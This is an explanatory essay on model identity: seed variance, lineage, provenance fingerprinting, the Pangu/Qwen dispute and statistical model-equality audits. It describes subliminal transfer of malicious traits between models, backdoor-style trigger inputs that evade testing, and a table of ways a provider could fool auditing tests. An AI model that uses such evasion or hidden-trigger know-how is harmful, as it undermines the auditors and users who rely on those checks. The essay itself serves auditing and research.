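Reruns of larger models seem to agree more closely. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart next-token predictions were across the same family of runs. Early in training the runs grew more alike, as each learned how common every word is. They then moved sharply apart when they began to use context, even though every run was still improving. After about 2,000 steps they slowly came together again. The larger models did so faster, and the smallest never did. The runs agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, the finished models were further apart than before training.

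Larger models have fewer reruns to compare. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a model on artificial tasks before ordinary pretraining improves it, using three seeds of a 3-billion-weight model. All three seeds showed large gains on two standard tests. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the scores of models without the extra training varied by 1.6 points between seeds. A researcher with one seed could have reported that the method helps with grammar or that it hurts.

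Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat than pretraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes rerunning one fine-tuning recipe with only the random seed changed. The model always chose its most probable token, so any spread in its scores came from training. That spread was roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy across five seeds on one small language test, which is a standard deviation of more than four points.

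An average over many tests varies less between runs than the score on a single test. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights whose last 10% of training was run three times on different data. The three averages over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, though on one of the ten the scores ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. These runs shared nine-tenths of their training, so they are closer to sisters of R1.1 than to a Rerun.

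A test of R1 is probably a fair guide to Rerun's overall ability score, but a much poorer guide to which questions Rerun will get wrong or how it will do on unusual inputs. How large a difference to tolerate is a separate decision. Regulators make a similar decision when a manufacturer changes how it makes a biological drug.

### Whether separately trained models converge

Some researchers think that the differences between models are shrinking. When a network processes an input, the activity of the units in one layer forms a list of numbers, called the network's representation of that input. Two models can be compared by checking whether inputs whose representations are close together in one model, such as "dog" and "cat", are also close together in the other. Their representations can't be compared number by number, for the same reason that their weights can't.

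In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models have different architectures and were trained on different kinds of data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes an experiment in which Huh gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and the captions to 11 language models. He found that the two sets of representations grew steadily more similar as the models became more powerful. Isola's explanation is that the two kinds of model are "both shadows of the same world".

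Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports a similar finding in another field. Seven models for simulating atoms that different teams developed independently organised atomic environments in very similar ways.

Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised three of the four MIT researchers, told Quanta he thinks they are wrong. He noted that the Wikipedia captions contained much the same information as the pictures by design, which is not true of most data.

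Another objection is that some common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows. For measures that use the whole pattern of distances, the score expected by chance grows as layers get wider relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match.

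Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which inputs correspond to which, recomputing the score many times, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. This removed most of the convergence in the overall patterns. Models still matched on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend because it calibrates a maximum over layers. They consider convergence of the overall patterns an open question.

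*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues, more basically, that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until somebody specifies which differences don't count, just as Geach argued that "same" needs a noun. If the comparison can stretch and rotate representations freely, almost any two models match when there are few enough inputs. If it has to preserve distances, models of different widths generally don't match.

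Models with similar internal representations can also still give different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights converge in how they represent their inputs but not in the later processing that turns those inputs into answers. Untrained models with random weights scored higher on similarity than trained ones, so part of the resemblance comes from shared architecture. In the *PolyPythias* reruns, internal representations of grammar and meaning likewise stayed similar across seeds, while answers agreed only moderately.

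Even if the Platonic hypothesis were true, convergence would only weakly support the recipe criterion. Under the hypothesis, models with different recipes also converge, so if convergence made two models the same, R2, Student and eventually a competitor's model would qualify as the same model as R1 just as well as Rerun would.

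## Sameness by descent

Under the descent criterion, two checkpoints are the same model if they belong to one lineage, which is the chain of training steps through which one checkpoint comes from another. This rule formalizes a common intuition. Nobody would call a competitor's model R1, even if it came to represent the world much as R1 does, because its weights come from a different training run.

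The rule has two readings. On the common-origin reading, two checkpoints are the same model if both descend from one pretraining run. On the direct-descent reading, one of the two must descend from the other. The table applies both readings to R1.1.

| Version | Same model as R1.1 by common origin? | Same model as R1.1 by direct descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | Yes |
| R1 | Yes | Yes |
| R1-q | Yes | No |
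| Outside tune | Yes | No |
| Rerun | No | No |
| R2 | No | No |
| Student | No | No |

On either reading, Base counts as the same model as R1.1 although Base barely behaves like an assistant, and Rerun does not, although its developer repeated R1's whole recipe. The readings differ on R1-q and Outside tune. Under direct descent, R1.1 is the same model as R1, and R1 is the same model as Outside tune, but R1.1 is not the same model as Outside tune. The relation isn't transitive, so it can't be used to count models. Letting sameness pass along chains would fix this, but it would also make R1.1 and Outside tune the same model by way of R1, which is the common-origin reading again.

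The common-origin criterion avoids this problem on the test family. It is also close to the EU's approach, which treats a model as the same model from its large pretraining run onwards.

### Species as lineages

Biologists and philosophers have argued over a similar rule for species. In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), the biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed that a species is an individual, in the philosophical sense of a particular thing with a beginning and an end. On this view, a tiger is part of its species rather than an example of a type, much as a cell is part of the tiger.

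The philosopher David Hull developed the idea of sameness by descent in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). Anything with atomic number 79 is gold, whatever its origin, but a species has a particular place in history. Hull held that if animals exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved again from a different lineage, they would be a new species.

This view explains how a model can "get better in May". An individual can change a great deal and remain the same one, as a caterpillar does, whereas a type can't lose the properties that define it. The view also explains why one name can cover a series of checkpoints, as "Claude Mythos Preview" did in AISI's tests.

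Rerun is in the same position as the second pterodactyl. An exact replay is a harder case, because the new file would have the same hash as R1's but would come from a second pretraining run. On a strict common-origin reading, these are two different models, even though nobody could tell the files apart. A follower of Hull can accept that result, but someone who only wants to know whether R1's test results still apply has no reason to accept it.

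The American philosopher Ruth Millikan wanted to know why people can learn about a whole kind from a few examples. Samples of gold are alike because they share a structure, while the members of what she calls a historical kind are alike because they were copied from one another or from a common pattern. That history makes their likeness more than a coincidence. A mechanic who has repaired one car of a given make and year knows where to find the parts in the next, because the factory built both to the same plan.

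Millikan's idea gives a good reason to care about descent, but not specifically about descent by weights. Rerun follows the same plan as R1, and Student copies R1's answers, so Rerun and Student both have some claim to belong to R1's historical kind.

Critics of the view that species are individuals have described cases like Rerun. In *Species* (1984), the philosopher Philip Kitcher discussed a North American lizard species that arose when two other species interbred, and whose females reproduce without males. He argued that if all these lizards died and the same cross produced them again, biologists could reasonably say that the species had returned.

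Michael Devitt objects in *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008) that history may explain how tigers came to have stripes, but a particular tiger grows stripes because of something inside it, mostly its genes. Similarly, R1.1 refuses a dangerous request because of its current weights, and its ancestry affects the answer only through what earlier training left in those weights.

### Branches, mergers and long chains

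R1.1 and Outside tune are both continuations of R1, made by different companies for different purposes, and they may behave very differently. If each were literally R1 at a later date, they would be a single model, which they aren't.

The entomologist Willi Hennig dealt with the same problem in biology by adopting the convention that a species ends when it splits into two new ones. The convention gives odd results for models, because R1 would stop existing on the day another company fine-tuned a copy, even though the original file was unchanged and R1's developer might never hear of it. It seems better to stop looking for one true continuation and treat "the R1 family" and "the R1.1 checkpoint" as names for two different kinds of thing.

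Engineers also combine models. If they average the weights of two fine-tuned versions of Base, the common-origin reading still works, because both parents come from one pretraining run. It fails when the parts come from different runs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that StripedHyena-Nous-7B apparently shares its embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and some other components with Mistral-7B, a model published by the French company Mistral. Other layers have no such connection.

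A model built with half its layers from R1 and half from R2 shares one pretraining run with R1 and another with R2. R1 and R2 share none, so the common-origin reading is no longer transitive either. Requiring every weight to come from a single run would avoid this problem, but then adding an adapter would be enough to make a new model, because the adapter's few extra weights are newly initialized.

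Llemma, a model for mathematics, descends from Meta's Llama 2 through CodeLlama. Zhu and colleagues put its further training at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number Meta used for Llama 2. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, count a model as related to its ancestor even after trillions of tokens of extra pretraining. Further training doesn't change a model's ancestry, so the descent criterion doesn't set a point at which it becomes a new model. A regulator can choose such a point, for example a certain share of the original computing power, but it would be an addition to the criterion.

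Distillation raises the opposite problem, since it can pass abilities from one model to another without copying any weights. Zhu and colleagues treat two models as independent if their initial random weights were independent, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Cisco's rules for model provenance instead count "formal" distillation as descent but exclude training on text that another model wrote, as Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Models don't have passports*. Under Cisco's rules, Student could count as a descendant of R1 or not, depending on whether its developer used R1's full next-token probabilities or only its written answers.

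Governments care about the transfer of a model's abilities, however they classify it. iTnews' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* reports an American allegation of "distillation activities at an industrial scale". The allegation makes sense only if copying a model's abilities can be wrong even without copying its weights, and a rule based on weights alone would not cover such cases.

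### What a shared start passes on

If ancestry matters only through its effect on the weights, it helps to know how large that effect is, and the barrier measurements described in the previous section are one way to find out. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used them in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* to test how early two training runs can separate and still end up in the same connected region.

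In "Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" (2020), Frankle et al. trained image classifiers for a set number of steps, copied each one, and finished training both copies with the images in different orders and with different random alterations. They counted the two copies as connected if error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between their final weights. When the copies were made before any training, so that they shared only their initial random weights, only the smallest network's copies were connected. For the larger networks, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing.

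Copies that split later in training did end up connected. They had to share the first 1.5% of training for a network called VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, both trained on small photographs. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they had to share 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. So for these networks, two checkpoints that share the first fifth of training have a connection that two sharing only their initial numbers lack. Frankle and colleagues tested only image classifiers and trained both copies on the same dataset, so post-training R1 for two different purposes is a harsher test. Connected models also don't necessarily give the same answers.

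The initial random weights leave a trace in the trained model. Zhang and Goldstein point out that one can rotate some of a network's internal coordinates, as well as reorder its units, without affecting its answers. Training changes weights only in directions that change the error, so in the ideal case it never moves a model along these neutral directions, and the model keeps its initial arrangement. Zhang and Goldstein therefore count two models as related if they started from the same random numbers, a criterion that can reveal ancestry but not ability.

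In 2025, however, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a shared starting point can affect models' behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, they gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output so that it contained only numbers, and fine-tuned a student on it. The student, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

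More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student this way. When the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after learning to write insecure code, students trained on its numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher almost never did.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed traits to each other. According to an OpenAI developer whom Cloud and colleagues cite, those two started from the same initial weights.

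Their theorem suggests why. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one very small training step *d*. Let *J* be the matrix of how the outputs on the student's training inputs change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then move by about *Jd*. If the student takes a small step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, it moves in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between its step and the teacher's is *d · JᵀJd* = |*Jd*|², which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and to a first approximation it gets no worse at whatever the teacher had learned. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* differs from the teacher's and the overlap can be negative.

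The theorem covers only the direction of one tiny training step, while real fine-tuning takes thousands. The experiments used simple traits and artificial data, and a student model only sometimes picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning through small adapters. The paper focuses on published models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

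If that diagnosis is right, hidden transfer in language models may depend as much on how people fine-tune as on ancestry. It can't be the whole explanation, since the theorem doesn't involve adapters, and Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect without adapters in small digit-recognising networks. Still, a developer who filters one model's output before training another on it has some reason to check whether the two share a base. Training a student model with fresh weights is safer.

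### Testing for descent

Developers don't always disclose a model's ancestry, so others have to infer it. For those with access to the weights, the best evidence is the order of a network's hidden units. Separate training runs put units that do the same job in different positions, whereas fine-tuning mostly leaves units where they are. Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check whether the two are in the same position.

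They tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. For each related pair, the probability that unrelated models would match so closely was too small for a 64-bit number to represent. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2. In a trial much like R1 and Rerun, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data, but from different initial weights and in a different order. They compared the models at four points with four tests. One of the 16 results would have counted as significant at the usual 5% level, which is about what chance would produce.

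The same experiments show that outputs can be misleading evidence of descent. By one measure of next-token predictions, CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two models that do not descend from it, Meta's first Llama and a model called Amber.

Someone hiding a model's origin can shuffle its units, which defeats the basic test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that matches units in two separate ways and checks whether the matchings agree. It still works after shuffling and some changes of architecture, and it traced the layers of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models back to particular layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B. Unlike the basic test, it has no mathematical guarantee on its false-alarm rate, though the rate was as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs.

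When a company offers a model only as an online service, a tester can examine only its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the suspect model and its possible parent short random prompts without an obvious continuation, and count how often both choose the same next token. They compare the suspect with a set of unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect matched R1 on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts and no control on more than 900, chance could hardly explain the gap, and the tester would declare R1 the parent.

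On more than 600 published models with up to 4 billion weights, 90–95% of the pairs that the tester flagged were related by descent, and it found 80–90% of all such pairs. Using more prompts helped it find descendants but also produced more false positives, because with enough data it began to detect similarities unrelated to descent. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, drawn at random from the more varied set of models, over 90% of the flagged pairs were unrelated. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

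A model's ancestry can differ from its influences, as with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. They share a family name, but according to NVIDIA's documentation, some descend from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own base models. Chang and colleagues counted the Qwen models among each Nemotron's nearest neighbours in two catalogues, one that compares weights and one that compares behaviour.

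| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own base models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share expected by chance | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The models built on NVIDIA's own base are no closer to Qwen in weights than chance would suggest, but they are closer in behaviour. This could be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, though the two catalogues differ in size and the comparison is rough. Chang and colleagues warn that similarity alone doesn't prove descent.

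### Pangu and Qwen

A public dispute in 2025 centered on this kind of evidence. On 30 June, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B with further training.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out HonestAGI's case. Each layer of a large language model contains four tables of weights for attention, the mechanism by which the model relates words to one another. The group measured the spread of the numbers in each table, layer by layer, which gave four curves for each model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

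They also checked known descendants. The curves of an NVIDIA model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 were almost identical to its parent's, and a Qwen mixture-of-experts model built from a smaller model still strongly resembled that smaller model. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports that the accusation also cited a copyright notice for "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code.

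Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that its Pangu model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

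The accusation that Huawei reused Qwen's weights is plausible but unproven. The copyright notice is weak evidence, because it shows only that Huawei reused code, which the company admits. The correlation deserves more attention, because Zhang and Goldstein found HonestAGI's method 99.6% accurate on a separate benchmark. Other fingerprints have proved less reliable, and *SELF* (2025) describes how an accuser could choose inputs that make one of them link two unrelated models, though HonestAGI's method uses no inputs. The weakness of HonestAGI's method is its small comparison group. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues treat as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If shared methods alone can produce scores at the top of that range, a company that borrowed Qwen's code and perhaps its settings might also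 score high without using its weights.

Even if HonestAGI is right, it would be strange to call Pangu the same model as Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is about five times the size and has a different design, and Huawei says it trained the model on 13 trillion tokens. Under the common-origin reading, they would still be one model. But people wanted to know whether Huawei had told the truth about its work and whether Alibaba deserved credit, and descent is the right thing to investigate for those questions.

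## Sameness by behaviour

A hospital that has tested R1 and then receives R1.1 wants to know whether the new version will do what the old one did, and probably doesn't care where the weights came from. Under the behaviour criterion, two versions are the same model if they have the same functional profile, which is the pattern of what a model does across a stated range of inputs.

The criterion comes in three strengths. Exact sameness requires two models to behave identically on every possible input. Because most models choose their words partly at random, this means giving every possible next token the same probability. Distributional sameness requires the same probabilities only on a stated set of inputs, such as the questions the hospital's staff ask. Sameness within a tolerance requires only that the models' scores on some test differ by no more than an agreed amount.

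Exact sameness handles one case better than hashing does, because it counts the 384 rearranged weights files described earlier as one model.

### What testing can establish

Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that testing can disprove exact sameness but never prove it. A single prompt on which two models differ proves that they are different functions, but models that agree on every tested prompt may still differ on another. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of ten tokens. Somebody could also alter a model so that it passes every known test and misbehaves on one particular input. Glukhov is most concerned about this in security work and regulated industries.

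He concludes that behaviour can't supply a criterion of identity, because functional identity is "undetermined, not merely difficult to empirically verify". This seems to go too far. Two models either give the same probabilities for every input or they don't, even if no tester can find out which. Comparing weights can also sometimes give better evidence than testing. If two weights files differ only in the order of their hidden units, the models compute the same function, aside from rounding.

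Nobody tests a program that adds two 64-bit numbers on all 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Engineers trust the program because they can reason about its code, which they can't yet do for the weights of a large model. Glukhov instead contrasts trained models with ordinary software by describing the software as fully testable in principle.

A tester who doesn't need certainty can compare two models on a random sample of the prompts that users send. Suppose R1 and R1-q agree on all 3,000 prompts in such a sample. If they disagreed on a share *p* of users' prompts, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on at most about 0.1% of users' prompts. In general, if the models agree on all *n* sampled prompts, the 95% upper bound on their rate of disagreement is about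 3/*n*.

This bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way. Sampling customer-service questions tells a tester nothing about chemistry questions or prompts written by an attacker. Random testing is also likely to miss rare triggers. If one prompt in a million sets off a behaviour in R1-q that R1 lacks, 3,000 random prompts will miss it about 99.7% of the time. The tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. A service that answers 100 million prompts a day would set it off about 100 times a day. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that appears in far fewer than one in a million prompts.

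### Tolerance and slow drift

Sameness within a tolerance is the easiest kind to check, but it isn't transitive. Suppose three successive versions of a model score 80, 81.5 and 83 on a test, and the tolerance is 2 points. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 3 points and don't match. This means the relation can't sort models into separate groups.

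Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a large change over many updates. Suppose a developer updates a model every month and counts the new version as the same model if it scores within 2 points of the previous one. If the score drops by 1.5 points a month, every update passes, but after a year the score has fallen from 80 to 62, so the first and last versions are different models by the developer's own standard.

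Glukhov suggests that anyone who relies on behaviour should specify bands or regions within which models count as equivalent. If every score from 80 up to 82 falls in one band, the relation is transitive. But 81.9 and 82.1 then count as different, even though they are closer than 80.1 and 81.9, which count as the same. The developer could instead compare every version with R1 rather than its predecessor. That limits total drift, but versions that score 78.5 and 81.5 would both match R1 at 80 without matching each other.

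The tolerance also has to allow for chance differences between test scores. If a model's true score is 80% and a tester measures it twice, using a different random set of 1,000 questions each time, the two results will differ by more than 2 points about a quarter of the time. A tolerance of 2 points would therefore often lead the tester to classify an unchanged model as a different one.

### Model Equality Testing

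An outsider can test whether two models have the same output distribution without seeing their weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples came from the same source.

The tester first fixes a set of prompts. The main experiments used 25, each giving the model 100 characters of a Wikipedia article to continue. The tester then collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service under test, with the temperature set so that both sample words at random.

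The next step needs a string kernel, a rule that gives any two pieces of text a similarity score. Gao and colleagues use a simple one that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

The tester combines these scores into a single distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the average similarity between two trusted answers, plus the average similarity between two answers from the service, minus twice the average similarity between a trusted answer and an answer from the service. If pairs of trusted answers match at 30% of positions, pairs from the service at 32%, and mixed pairs at 25%, the MMD is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. If all the answers had come from the same source, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

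The MMD will differ a little from zero by chance, so the tester needs a threshold. To set it, the tester draws both samples from the trusted copy, computes the MMD, repeats this 1,000 times, and takes the value that only 5% of the results exceed. A service fails the test if its MMD is above the threshold, which happens only 5% of the time if the service is running the same model as the trusted copy.

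The test can also make the opposite mistake and pass a service that is running something else. Its power is the probability that it avoids this mistake, and a pass means little if the power is low. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against a range of compressed models and watermarked models, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern that marks it as machine-written. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

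Two models can behave differently and still have a low MMD, even with unlimited data, because this kernel compares each position separately. Suppose model A answers "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half, while model B splits evenly between "red van" and "blue car". At each position the two models use the same words equally often, so the MMD is zero, but they never give the same answer. If "red car" is correct, A is right half the time and B never is. Other kernels avoid this problem. One of them, which counts only answers that match in full, had less power in the experiments, and a small sample may contain no such matches.

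Gao and colleagues used the test in the summer of 2024 to audit 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. A service failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of the four on Amazon Bedrock. By MMD, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

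Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies in the audit, and its services passed every test. He and his co-authors disclose the connection and have published their code and data, so others can check the result.

A failed audit shows that a service differs from the reference, but not that the service is worse or that anyone cheated. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two services accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Trivial faults can also cause a failure, and under a strict reading of distributional sameness, even a missing space makes a different model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the MMD test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face. The model failed in every trial because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored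 the space, it failed in about 21% of trials.

### Tests with more access and less

Zhu, Ye and colleagues propose a test that asks the service for only one answer per prompt and compares it with 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. The trusted copy scores each answer by how high its tokens rank in the copy's own list of likely next tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the other 100, so over many prompts the positions should be spread evenly. An uneven spread means that the service is running something else.

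In one simulation, a provider sent some requests to the right model and the rest to an altered one. Averaged over every possible split, the test detected a 4-bit version of a small Llama model about 64% of the time. It detected an 8-bit version of Google's Gemma model about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate.

DiFR, the method described earlier that fixes the random seed, is more sensitive because it leaves the provider almost no choice of token. A simpler check measures the average probability that the trusted copy assigns to the service's text. Karvonen and colleagues got a compressed model past that check by adjusting its temperature until its average matched the original's, but the same adjustment didn't work against DiFR. They also found that honest set-ups can differ as much as dishonest ones. On one Qwen model, switching between two common serving programs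 produced differences about as large as rounding the stored intermediate results to 8 bits. They leave the user to decide whether that counts as noise.

Some tests look for changes over time and need no trusted copy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a service the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the service reports for the first token of its reply. On small models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. By a test this sensitive, almost any R1.1 would be a new model, even if no user could notice the difference.

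Over more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services and found 37 probable changes, 34 of them to models with openly published weights. The providers they contacted either didn't reply or wouldn't give details. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 services, which fits the innocent explanation of OpenAI's many system fingerprints, although the fingerprint survey took place in 2026. The tracking compared each day's replies with the previous day's and ignored small shifts, so it would have missed a model that drifted slowly enough.

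Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up evidence over time using statistics called e-values, which allow it to stop at any point. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without reported probabilities. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can then greatly change how often each one appears.

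Other tools try to recognise a model despite small changes. One is *LLMmap*, a tool for security testers (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which sends an application eight prompts. A prompt may ask who created the model, make a harmful request or mix several languages. A classifier trained on the answers of 42 models then picks the most likely one. It was right 95.3% of the time, even with system prompts and settings that were not in its training data. For models left out of its training and added to its database afterwards, it was right 81.2% of the time. It did worst on Meta's Llama 3 70B, which it confused with close relatives, including a version that another company had fine-tuned.

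Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Pasquini and colleagues found that OpenChat 3.5, an openly published model, claimed to be ChatGPT. They attribute such errors mostly to training on other models' outputs, so Student might well claim to be R1.

The table sets out what each test needs and how a provider who knows the test could try to beat it.

| Test | What the tester needs | How an informed provider could respond |
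|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers, plus a trusted copy or earlier answers | Recognise the repeated test prompts and send them to the right model |
| Rank test | Text answers, plus a trusted copy and its probabilities | Send the right model any prompts likely to produce unusual ranks (nobody has tested this) |
| DiFR on tokens | The weights, the provider's method of choosing tokens, and a shared seed | If the tester has no seed and checks only at temperature zero, serve the right model only at that setting |
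| DiFR on internal activity | The weights, plus a compressed record of the model's activity from the provider | Produce the text some other way, then run the right model over it to make a matching record |
| Log-probability tracking | Reported probabilities, which 23% of the services on one large gateway supply | Recognise the one-letter prompt, store its answer, or refuse very short requests |
| LLMmap | Text answers, plus a database of known models | Replace refusals and statements about the model's maker with another model's answers |

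The rank test uses ordinary user questions, so its prompts are hard to pick out. A provider could fake DiFR's record of internal activity, but this would not save money because the provider would still have to run the right model. The defence against LLMmap cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but the accuracy recovered when Pasquini and colleagues switched to other kinds of prompt.

None of these tests can show why behaviour changed. In three incidents in 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of the Grok chatbot on the social network X. A behavioural test could flag such a change just as it would flag new weights, so it identifies the served system rather than the weights alone.

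### Kinds held together by a mechanism

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account of kinds whose members need not be exactly alike. In *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999), he treats a species as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Tigers, for example, tend to have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat because they interbreed and develop in similar ways. No single property is essential, so a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger.

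R1 has a cluster of this kind, which might include its knowledge, its style of refusing and its typical mistakes. The mechanism is its weights, which produce all of them. This gives a tester some reason, beyond the sampling argument, to generalise from the answers they have seen. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming data, and their test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles, so apparently unrelated behaviours do depend on the same weights. Student, by contrast, resembles R1 because it was trained to copy R1's answers to certain prompts, and nothing in particular keeps the two alike on other prompts.

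Carl Craver, a philosopher of science, objects in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that nature doesn't settle which mechanism to count, or where one mechanism ends and the next begins, so human interests help determine the boundaries between kinds. Pretraining gives R1 most of its general knowledge, and Outside tune probably shares that knowledge. Post-training gives R1 its habits of refusal, which Outside tune may have lost. Whether the two models are of one kind therefore depends on which of these processes one counts.

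Boyd can accept this, because he thought a good classification has to fit the world's causal structure well enough to support the predictions and explanations people want from it. People's interests determine what a classification is for, but not which classification works. Someone who wants to predict refusals can't look only at pretraining, because refusals come mostly from post-training. This reply doesn't settle whether two versions are "the same model" unless the person asking says what they want to predict.

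### The test family by behaviour

Under exact sameness, the test family almost certainly contains eight models, since any change to the weights other than a neutral rearrangement will shift some probabilities. The count is the same under distributional sameness for any reasonably broad set of prompts, although a tester with few samples might fail to tell R1 from a lightly compressed R1-q.

Sameness within a tolerance gives more varied results. The scores below are invented. The first test measures general knowledge, the second measures how often the model refuses dangerous requests, and the tolerance is 2 points.

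| Version | Knowledge | Same as R1? | Refusals | Same as R1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 79 | Yes | 10 | No |
| R1 | 80 | Yes | 95 | Yes |
| R1-q | 79.5 | Yes | 94.5 | Yes |
| R1.1 | 81.5 | Yes | 96 | Yes |
| Rerun | 80.5 | Yes | 94 | Yes |
| R2 | 88 | No | 96.5 | Yes |
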